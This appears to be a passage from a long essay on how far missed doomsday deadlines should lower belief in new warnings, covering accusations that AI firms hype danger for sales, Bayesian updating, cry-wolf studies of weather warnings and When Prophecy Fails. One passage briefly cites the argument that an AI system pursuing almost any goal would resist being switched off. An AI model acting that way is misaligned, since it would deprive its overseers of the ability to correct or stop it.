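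Advocates with good evidence that politicians will lose interest within a year may be tempted to say that "the world has one year left." That is a more powerful appeal, but it is a claim about the problem itself, which their evidence doesn't support. A short policy window is a reason to lobby now, but it gives a researcher much less reason to drop a ten-year project, unless the project's results would help to pass the law.

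### Companies that warn about their own products

Some sceptics think AI companies have a commercial reason to sound alarmed. They often call such alarm "criti-hype", a term that Vice traces to a blog post by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel aimed it mainly at critics who accepted a company's boasts about its technology and recast them as dangers. Jones uses it for the companies' own exaggerated self-criticism, which he thinks they use to promote the power of their products.

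A company can advertise an AI system by warning that it could take over the world, because such a system would have to be extremely good at planning, persuasion and programming, and customers pay for those abilities. Manufacturers usually deny that their products are dangerous. DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, disputed the case against them for years, but nobody bought a refrigerant for its effect on the ozone layer. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, make much the same charge.

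In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that hype creates "the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity", so investors hurry in for fear of missing out. He adds that promises about AGI are set so far in an undefined future that people can hardly check them. He bases this theory on statements by AI leaders, so it shows how urgent claims could attract money but doesn't measure how much they did attract.

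Critics also disagree about what the companies want. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the talk of slowing down is marketing before an IPO (a company's first sale of shares to the public), meant to calm a public that has turned against AI. A company might want both, but it would need rather different messages to frighten people into demanding laws and to reassure them before a share sale.

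Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested a slowdown in AI development days after filing confidentially for its IPO. The suggestion applied only if other developers agreed and somebody could enforce it, so the company risked little by making it. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, so it was likely to issue a warning around the time of its filing whatever its motive. Jacobin observes that such warnings have not hurt business, but that would also be true if investors ignored them. Evidence that warnings raise sales or share prices would support the critics much better.

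The usual reply is that warnings invite regulation, which most companies try to avoid. Sacks' hostility suggests that Anthropic did suffer some political harm. But the strength of this reply depends on the kind of regulation. A large company might welcome paperwork that its smaller rivals cannot afford. A limit on how capable any model may become would restrict the leading companies most, so supporting one is better evidence that a company believes its own warnings.

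The commercial explanation is weaker for people who leave. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, his former employer, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Few people would do that for a belief they did not hold. His refusal is weaker evidence that the belief is correct, partly because the most worried employees are the most likely to resign. If a thousand employees' private estimates were scattered at random around the truth, the most alarmed employee's estimate would be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations.

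### What a motive proves

A motive matters because it changes how often a person would give a warning that was false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain window is about to close. A disinterested expert would announce it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing that announcement should raise the listener's estimate to about 47%. A fundraiser might announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not, and then the estimate should rise only to 14%. If the fundraiser would say it regardless, the estimate stays at 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

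The estimate doesn't fall below 10% in any of these cases. A sales pitch may be worthless as evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety, and sceptics are mistaken if they conclude that a claim is false because the person making it has a motive. Sceptics can have motives too. Sacks is a technology entrepreneur, and Jones was writing for Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against the AI industry.

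Unlike testimony, an argument has steps that people can check without trusting whoever made it. Consultants earned a great deal from the year 2000 problem, and Edison wanted to damage his competitors, but the faulty card terminals and the dangerous wiring were real.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, rejects the forecast but defends Coxon against false claims about how long he worked at Anthropic and an unsupported charge that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks Coxon can report what people inside the AI companies believe, because he worked at two of them for about three years in total. Whether those people are right is a separate question, partly outside Coxon's expertise.

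Many warnings about AI combine argument and testimony. Anyone can look for flaws in the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off. But when a company says its unreleased model behaved dangerously in private tests, the public has only the company's word, so the company's motives remain fully relevant until outsiders can run the tests themselves.

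## How far should missed deadlines lower belief in the next one?

A listener can weigh a missed deadline in the same way as a speaker's motive, by comparing how likely a quiet outcome was if the danger was real with how likely it was if there was no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, applies that comparison to the listener's earlier odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the outcome if the danger is real / chance of the outcome if it is not)

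If a quiet year was likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the listener should hardly change their mind. If the forecaster had called disaster almost certain, the fraction is close to 0, and a single quiet year should greatly lower the listener's belief in the claim.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander considers the fear that Vladimir Putin would start a wider war if the United States gave Ukraine more powerful weapons. Ukraine received rockets, missiles and fighter jets without that happening, and some commentators concluded that the worriers had been wrong. Alexander gives even starting odds to two theories, one in which each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a nuclear weapon and one in which there is no chance. The probability of three deliveries without a nuclear strike is 0.98³, or about 0.941, under the first theory and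 1 under the second. Belief in the 2% risk therefore falls from 50% to 0.941/1.941, or 48.5%. It would take 109 such deliveries to bring it below 10%.

His other case is an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who warns before each election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Suppose Penny puts the chance at 90% per term, and a listener had put it at 0.00001%. If the listener now thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, they should average them, which gives 45%. Then three Republican terms pass and elections continue. If Penny was right, the chance of that was 0.1³, or 0.001. If the listener's original figure was right, it was almost 1. The listener's trust in Penny's figure drops from 50% to 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1%, and their new estimate for the next term is 0.1% of 90%, or 0.09%.

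Three missed deadlines can be very weak or very strong evidence against the next one, depending on how probable the campaigner said each prediction was. A count of failed predictions is therefore not enough without the stated probabilities, and most of the campaigners whose dates have passed gave none. A defender can say afterwards that "could" meant 2%, but a listener can fairly ask whether a 2% chance would have justified the campaigner's demands.

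Alexander also argues that a failed warning should lower belief no further than the estimate listeners would have made without it. If a pundit says that Fidel Castro will die this year and he doesn't, listeners should drop whatever trust they had gained in the pundit and go back to the actuarial table, which gives the chance of death at each age. They shouldn't conclude that Castro is less likely to die than other men his age.

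### Rising and flat hazards

In the same essay, a doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against 250 mg, and later 500 mg, and seems to be wrong each time. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

The doctor's advice was sensible throughout because the danger grew with the dose. Alexander's whole argument depends on the hazard rate rising until the harm becomes very likely. A patient who survives 100 mg hasn't shown that 1,000 mg is safe. Penny's warnings don't meet this condition, since nothing makes a dictatorship more likely at each election than at the one before. She can't claim that the danger has been building up, so three terms without a dictatorship are evidence about the fourth.

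Alexander admits he made the patient's mistake. He dismissed worries about President Joe Biden's mental decline in 2024, partly because Biden had performed well after similar accusations in 2020 and 2022. But Alexander estimated that a man Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so two years without checking had added about 8% to the risk, whatever the accusers' motives.

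The weak point is the condition that the harm will eventually come. Anyone convinced of that can explain away every year without it, even if they are wrong. The condition therefore needs its own evidence, and the three causes with the longest records of dated warnings differ a good deal in the evidence they have for it.

AI meets this condition at least in part. Alexander applies the doctor's story to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. Critics complained that people had already worried about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ operations, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. The bill's threshold was 10²⁶. Alexander treats these figures as doses, and the lack of disasters from small models is indeed little evidence that much more capable ones are safe. But he shows only that AI has to become powerful. The chance of a catastrophe also depends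 on safeguards, which can improve at the same time. Cars became faster during the twentieth century while deaths per mile fell. An advocate who relies on a rising hazard therefore has to argue that safeguards are falling behind.

Climate change meets the condition for physical thresholds such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Getting through 1°C of warming without a collapse doesn't show that 2°C is safe, and the hazard will keep rising until emissions reach net zero. But the campaigners behind the hundred-month clock claimed that a chance to act would disappear, and later emission pathways are evidence against that claim, however dangerous further warming is.

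Paul Ehrlich's theory was that population growth would cause famine. The population has grown every decade since 1968 and has more than doubled overall, yet recorded famine deaths have stayed below the level of the 1970s. This shows that he was wrong about the effect of population growth, not only about the timing.

### The letter in the desk

Even when a real deadline lies ahead, a run of quiet periods has two effects that people easily confuse. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates them with a puzzle. An assistant puts a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers 80% of the time, with each drawer equally likely, and leaves it somewhere else 20% of the time. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

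The easiest way to solve this is to imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. Each empty drawer rules out one place, so after seven, three places are left, including the last drawer.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
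| 7 | 33% | 33% |

In general, with n drawers, a starting probability L and i empty drawers, the chance for the next drawer is

L / (n − iL)

and the chance for the desk as a whole is (n − i) times as large. The searcher is right to become more hopeful about the next drawer and less hopeful about the desk.

Hardly anybody works this out unaided. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about either the whole desk and the next bus on a late-night route, or the next drawer and whether a bus would come at all. None gave a fully correct set of numbers, and only 12 correctly judged whether each probability would rise or fall. In two-thirds of the answers, the student held one of the probabilities fixed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" When the researchers drew the two places outside the desk as locked drawers, 18 of 54 new students solved the desk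 problem, but none of those 18 could then solve the equivalent bus problem.

Suppose the drawers are five-year periods and the letter is a disaster that a forecaster expects, with 80% probability, within 40 years. After 35 quiet years, the chance of disaster in the next period has more than tripled, which a sceptic who laughs at the next warning overlooks. But the chance of it coming at all within the 40 years has fallen from 80% to 33%, so an advocate is wrong to say that disaster must be close because it hasn't come yet. If the advocate starts out certain (L = 1), each failure makes the next period look more dangerous and leaves the overall belief unchanged. Sherlock Holmes reasons this way about a pearl hidden in one of six plaster busts, and the story has him find it in the last one.

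After the eighth empty drawer, the searcher has nowhere left to look in the desk. A forecaster who then announces eight new periods, again with 80% probability, has made a second forecast, and the failure of the first should lower trust in it. Each failed round multiplies the forecaster's odds by 0.2 relative to a rival who always said that nothing would happen, so trust in the forecaster that began at 50% falls to 17% after one round, 4% after two and less than 1% after three.

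But a forecaster can be right to move a predicted date. At the start, the forecaster's median was the end of the fifth period, because five of the ten places came before it. After four quiet periods, six places remain and the median is the end of the seventh. The quiet alone justifies moving the date by ten years, so an honest forecaster would be wrong to keep the original one.

The passage of time without the predicted event can, on its own, only push a median forecast later, and usually not by much. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to late 2029 in about nine months, then moved earlier again during 2026. The first change is too large to come from a few uneventful months, and the second is in the wrong direction, so both must have come from new evidence or judgement, which a listener can ask to see.

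### What survivors can learn

As Rode pointed out about climate forecasts, people can only ever see a forecast of extinction fail, however good the forecasters are. If ten forecasters each correctly gave a 10% chance of extinction on a separate occasion, people would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. If they did survive, they would have a list of ten failed predictions and no successes.

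Some people go further and say that survival is no evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed anything else. Imagine a thousand safe worlds and a thousand dangerous ones, where each dangerous world has a 50% chance of extinction per century. After three centuries, all the safe worlds and about 125 of the dangerous ones still have people in them. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should put the chance that it is dangerous at 125/1,125, or 11%, down from 50%, so on this reasoning survival is good evidence of safety. The objection is that there may be only one world, and anyone there who could observe anything was bound to find themselves alive.

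The philosopher John Leslie answered with the story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but it would be foolish not to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. That seems right, and it means that a long record without disaster counts against very high estimates of extinction risk. The record can still mislead us about how often near-total disasters strike, because the worlds with the worst luck have no survivors to record them.

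Survivorship bias doesn't apply to most failed deadlines, including Ehrlich's for famines and C. P. Snow's for nuclear explosions, because it matters only when the harm would leave almost no one to record it.

### Choosing what to count

A sceptic who cites past failures has chosen which failures are relevant. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, groups Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI with religious predictions of the end of the world and Ehrlich's predicted famines, and concludes that history will prove him "just as wrong as Ehrlich". This reference class, like the Issues & Insights list, contains only failed predictions. Palladium's more careful *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats the number of expected technological apocalypses, and the similar ways the ideas spread, as signs of a common pattern, but accepts that each prediction has its own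 reasoning and needs separate evaluation. A common pattern may explain why people are ready to believe such warnings, but it doesn't show whether a particular mechanism works.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander shows how much the base rate can depend on the choice of reference class. One person can say that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. Another can say that a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one died out each time, so the base rate is about 100%. Online rationalists call this exchange "reference class tennis".

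Neither class supports its round number, even taken at face value. The rule behind the earlier estimate of nuclear risk, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or 93%, for the species. Both classes are also flawed, because most inventions could not have killed everybody and earlier human species did not design their successors. A better class would contain only cases in which a similar mechanism might have caused a similar harm, and somebody would have to define it before looking at the results. Very few cases would remain, since only three of the technological warnings examined earlier were complete now-or-never claims.

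A large reference class can still make a rule look more useful than it is. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, a person who dismisses every alarm will be right 99% of the time but will miss the real one. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, adds that experts who all rely on the same rule of thumb don't provide independent evidence. If five sceptics each cite the list of failed predictions, a listener has heard only one argument.

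### The case against living at a special time

Some sceptics doubt AI warnings without looking at anybody's record. They find it suspicious that the most important events in history should happen in their own lifetimes. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, objected on these grounds to claims by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and many others. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a privileged place, and deBoer wants people to be equally reluctant to assume that they live at a privileged time. If humanity lasts 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, the person sees only 0.033% of history. (He mistakenly wrote 0.33%.) A claim that such a short period is special would need extraordinary evidence, particularly since people tend to overrate their own era.

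Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right fraction depends on what kind of event is in question.

- Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over the calendar, so 0.03% is correct for the biggest strike in human history.
- Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.
- Inventions are spread over technical and economic progress. Alexander estimates, from economic output and productivity, that roughly 15% of all proportional progress has happened during deBoer's lifetime.

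There have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so Alexander doubles the 15% and gets about a 30% chance of another in a lifetime. Adding the probabilities overstates the figure slightly, and the usual formula for random events gives 26%. The larger problem is that the estimate rests on only two events. If such changes strike at random, a record of two is compatible with anything from about a 4% to a 66% chance per lifetime. The estimate is enough to show that deBoer's 0.033% is wrong for a technological revolution, but not that one is coming. It also can't be used to judge whether the revolution would be a disaster. Alexander suggests 7% for an apocalypse but admits he doesn't know how to calculate this chance.

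The philosopher William MacAskill made a stronger version of the sceptical case in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). To work out whether altruists should spend now or save, he measured how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. At a real return of 5%, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so if the present isn't unusual, people later could probably do much more with it. In the urgency formula, U would then be negative.

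MacAskill's first argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are, it is one in 100 million. Raising even that second chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies them by about 3.

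MacAskill concedes that people often have good reason to believe something that was very improbable beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards had a chance of 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet the dealer can trust what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" in the same way, because there is a ready alternative explanation, that the person making it has reasoned badly. One of his examples is from the third century BC, when the statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages" and urged him to conquer his rivals at once.

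MacAskill's other argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and researchers developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to use resources even better. He does accept two reasons why the present might be unusual. Everybody still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing too fast to last. Even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks these reasons make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, which still leaves plenty of time to wait.

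MacAskill's doubt applies to the claim that this decade will settle the whole future, and to advice that altruists should spend everything on that basis. Most now-or-never claims don't depend on the present being so important. Governments had good reason to restrict CFCs in the 1980s even if some later century turns out to matter more.

### How to set the starting point

The small number in MacAskill's argument depends on assuming that humanity has an enormous future. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, pointed out that people who think the present is critical usually think so because humanity might not survive it. If a vast future were guaranteed, nobody would have an urgent reason to prevent extinction. We should therefore treat the size of the future population as uncertain. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the probability of being among the million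 most influential is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N.

The average of 1/N can be much higher than 1 divided by the average of N. If N is equally likely to be 1 or 99, its average is 50, and 1/50 is 2%, but the average of 1/N is just over 50%. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That alone makes the probability at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. A believer in the hinge would still need strong evidence, but not impossibly strong evidence. The 10% is close to what the two sides are arguing about, so the example shows that MacAskill's low figure was not neutral, but it doesn't establish a higher one.

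Mogensen also used the argument from growing knowledge against its author. The argument implies that people now are more influential than anyone in the past, and that claim also needs extraordinary evidence if the claim to be exceptional does.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed a different starting point, which MacAskill discusses in a footnote. An extinction or a permanent seizure of power can happen only once, and an early one rules out later ones, so the probability should be higher for early periods and fall away over time. The rule for estimating a hazard rate from a quiet record then applies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. Counting lifetimes instead of centuries raises this to about 5%, since the people of one modern century are such a large share of everybody who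 has lived. (Ord prefers a variant that halves both figures.)

MacAskill objects that the method's result changes with the reference class, and that the method would have led early people to expect the most influential people to be among them. Applied to other superlatives, it would also make the first person who ever lived quite likely to be the funniest. These are good objections to using the method for "most influential person", but they are weaker against using it for an event that can happen only once, which is the kind advocates warn about.

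### How fast evidence can overcome it

Alexander thinks people worry too much about such starting points. A baby has only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but one who sees the Hollywood sign from the window should be nearly certain of having been born there, because hardly any babies born elsewhere would see it. The arguments for a decisive century are weaker evidence, because people can find them convincing even if the conclusion is false. If people would find arguments of this quality convincing in one of every hundred cases where the conclusion is false, those arguments can multiply the odds by at most 100, however convincing they feel.

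| Starting point | Before the evidence | After multiplying the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Mogensen, 10% chance of a last generation | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 770 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Ord, counting lifetimes | 5% | 84% |

The first two rows give the chance of being among the most influential people, while the last two give the chance that a decisive event happens this century, which explains part of the spread. The rest comes from assumptions nobody can test directly. With evidence of the same strength, one person ends up almost certain the claim is false and another fairly confident it is true.

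Measurements can change belief more than arguments can, because they are less likely to look convincing by mistake. In 2020 MacAskill described the evidence for a decisive century as informal arguments that mostly did not rest on data or trends. He has since changed his mind considerably. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of progress compressed into a decade, and an 80,000 Hours interview with him has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". If he had really held the 1-in-100-million starting point, he would probably have needed extraordinarily strong new evidence about AI to move so far in five years. More probably, he had never been as sure of the starting point as the calculation required.

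## Do missed deadlines cost a cause its credibility?

Bayes' rule determines how much a missed deadline should lower belief in the next warning. Audiences may react more strongly than that, or hardly at all. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly with weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and record which came true. Researchers call a drop in people's response after false warnings the cry-wolf effect.

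### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. If false alarms make people careless, tornadoes should kill more people in places where a larger share of warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested this on American casualties from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in that local share increased expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

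That is a large effect, but the evidence is indirect, because the two economists counted casualties, not whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning how they had responded. The 804 respondents were less likely to have protected themselves if they lived in counties with higher false-alarm ratios, but the ratio did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. False alarms might have weakened people's habit of responding without their noticing, or the ratio might reflect something else about those counties.

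Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people had acted after a warning. They surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 36–39%. The surveys relied on people's memories of what they had done, and they could have missed a small effect. The sampling error allows a fall of up to about 8% in the odds of acting for each standard deviation increase in the share of false warnings.

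Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. According to Trainor and colleagues, most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also found no cry-wolf effect. The field evidence ranges from no effect to a fairly serious one, and the studies that asked people directly disagree.

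### An experiment with frost

A laboratory experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. Depending on the group, a computer aid recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the participants who received advice also saw the chance of frost.

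*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and cost is the average expected cost per night.

| Aid advises salt from | False alarms | Trust: advice only | Trust: with probability | Cost: advice only | Cost: with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
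| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received the most false alarms trusted the aid less, followed it less and made worse decisions than those whose aid used the 20% threshold. The researchers called this a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Showing the probability helped more than cutting false alarms. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, probably because lowering the rate below 64% did not significantly improve compliance.

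The best advice in this game was to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%, because the penalty was five times the cost of salt. But 64% of the recommendations to salt under that rule were false alarms. When a disaster would cost much more than the precaution, a forecaster who warns at the right times will usually seem to have been wrong. Forecasters who respond by warning less often will miss more disasters, so stating the probability makes more sense.

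The experiment covered only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, from 53% to 68%, and the students had little more than a few dollars at stake. More recent laboratory work suggests that people are not very sensitive to false alarms about rare events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked people how much they would pay for warnings of differing accuracy. When the bad event was unlikely, people did not reduce their offers enough to reflect the cost of extra false alarms. They seemed to treat false alarms and missed events as the same kind of error.

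### Tired of true alarms

People may also stop responding to warnings for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air raid alerts that a phone app sent to civilians after the full-scale invasion. An earlier version of the study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million devices. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but their response weakened over time. The researchers found that what people learned about the alerts' reliability could not explain the decline. The response was weakest where people had lived longest under a state of emergency, which suggests fatigue.

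In Ukraine, even people in real and immediate danger responded less to alarms as the months passed. This counts against the assumption campaigners sometimes make that they can keep repeating an alarm as long as it is accurate.

### From local warnings to global ones

A tornado warning differs from a claim that the world has 12 years left in ways that affect credibility. Residents learn within an hour whether the tornado came, and about a quarter of the warnings come true, which gives them a reason to keep listening. A global deadline takes years to expire, and many people will have forgotten it by then. But people cannot come to trust warnings of global catastrophe by seeing one come true now and then. The closest comparison is in Lim and colleagues' data, where about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recorded tornado warning had been false. Even they knew from the news that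 tornadoes killed people elsewhere.

Global warnings also have organised opponents. Sceptics of climate policy and AI regulation circulate lists of expired deadlines, whereas nobody gains politically by listing tornadoes that failed to arrive. Responding to a global warning can also be harder to undo. A family can return to normal after sheltering for half an hour, but a government that closes an industry because of a false alarm gives many people a lasting grievance.

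Volcanic evacuations are somewhat closer to global warnings, because they are rare and expensive. In 1976 the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from the area around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and no major eruption followed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper, reports that later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn at other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. (The paper places the volcano on Saint Vincent, which has another of the same name.) However, the evacuation also set off a bitter public quarrel between French scientists.

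Writers have claimed that missed climate deadlines damage credibility more often than they have measured the damage. Mike Hulme and his co-authors expected expired deadlines to make people cynical. Hayes (2021), in *The climate emergency*, says that deadlines can provoke "cry-wolf responses that undermine the credibility of climate science" but gives no data. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 37% in March 2016 to 45% in March 2017. The hundred-month clock ran out between the two polls. This is a weak test of the clock's effect, because probably few Americans had heard of the British countdown, and Donald Trump's election in the same months may have raised concern.

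In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans to read predictions of sea-level rise. Readers trusted the scientists more if the prediction included a best and a worst case, which suggests one way scientists might protect their credibility. The gain disappeared if the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. The experiment measured trust before the outcome was known. To measure the effect of a missed deadline, researchers would have to remind a random half of their participants that an earlier deadline had passed, and then give everyone the same new warning.

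### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous study of how a missed deadline affects a movement's own members concluded that it does not drive them away. The study followed a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets were sending her messages. The messages said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

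The three psychologists reported in their 1956 book, *When Prophecy Fails*, that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When neither saucers nor flood arrived, Martin said she had received a message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. He argued that people who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could not easily admit it was false, so they sought new believers to reassure themselves.

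Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute nearly all of this. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin had tried to convert high-school pupils, and her most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had sent flying-saucer magazines her messages and planned a book of her teachings. So the group's later approach to the press was not the sudden change the theory required.

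Kelly also found that the researchers had helped to produce what they described. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him and made a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. After that, Martin wrote the message saying the world had been spared.

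The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly calls this recanting, but it also reinterprets the prophecy so that it had not quite failed. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, and points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs. Both points can be true, because Martin and the Laugheads abandoned the dated claim but kept the general belief behind it.

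Other studies support Kelly's account of what usually happens. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed predictions did not find the surge in recruitment that Festinger described, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) argued that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups, but Kelly found that two of its five examples had broken up immediately and a third had lost many members. Groups that survive are easier to study, which makes survival look more common than it is. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly concludes that the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups that based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's visions.

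If the same is true of campaigns, those that take their dates from published science should lose fewer supporters than those that rely on one person's word. But a sect is an extreme case. Most supporters of a climate charity have not quit their jobs over a date, so they have less to explain when the date passes and less reason to leave.

### Four ways to handle an expired date

Martin's group used all four of the common responses within a few months, and campaigns have used similar ones.

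**Re-dating** replaces the old deadline with a later one. Martin's followers waited for several saucers on the night of 20 December and again on Christmas Eve. Hayes recalls Prince Charles saying in 2008 that 18 months were left to stop a climate disaster. In July 2019 the prince told Commonwealth foreign ministers that the next 18 months would be decisive.

People can keep a failed prediction by **reinterpreting** what it meant. Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The Ehrlichs likewise stood by the message of *The Population Bomb* in 2009, long after its deadline had passed and its forecast had failed.

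In **credit-taking**, a group claims that it prevented the predicted disaster. Martin's message that her group's light had prevented the flood is the clearest example, since no evidence could count against it. Engineers who worked on the year 2000 problem made the same kind of claim with much better support, because they could point to faults they had repaired.

**Quiet abandonment** means no longer mentioning the prediction. Martin went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 volumes her followers compiled, and a later student he contacted had never heard of it. Greta Thunberg deleted her tweet about fossil fuels in early 2023, a few months before its five-year deadline passed.

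Quietly dropping a missed deadline probably harms a campaign least, since most people don't keep track of old predictions. But it leaves the public with no explanation of what went wrong, and critics who do keep track can supply their own.

### The backlash feared in 2023

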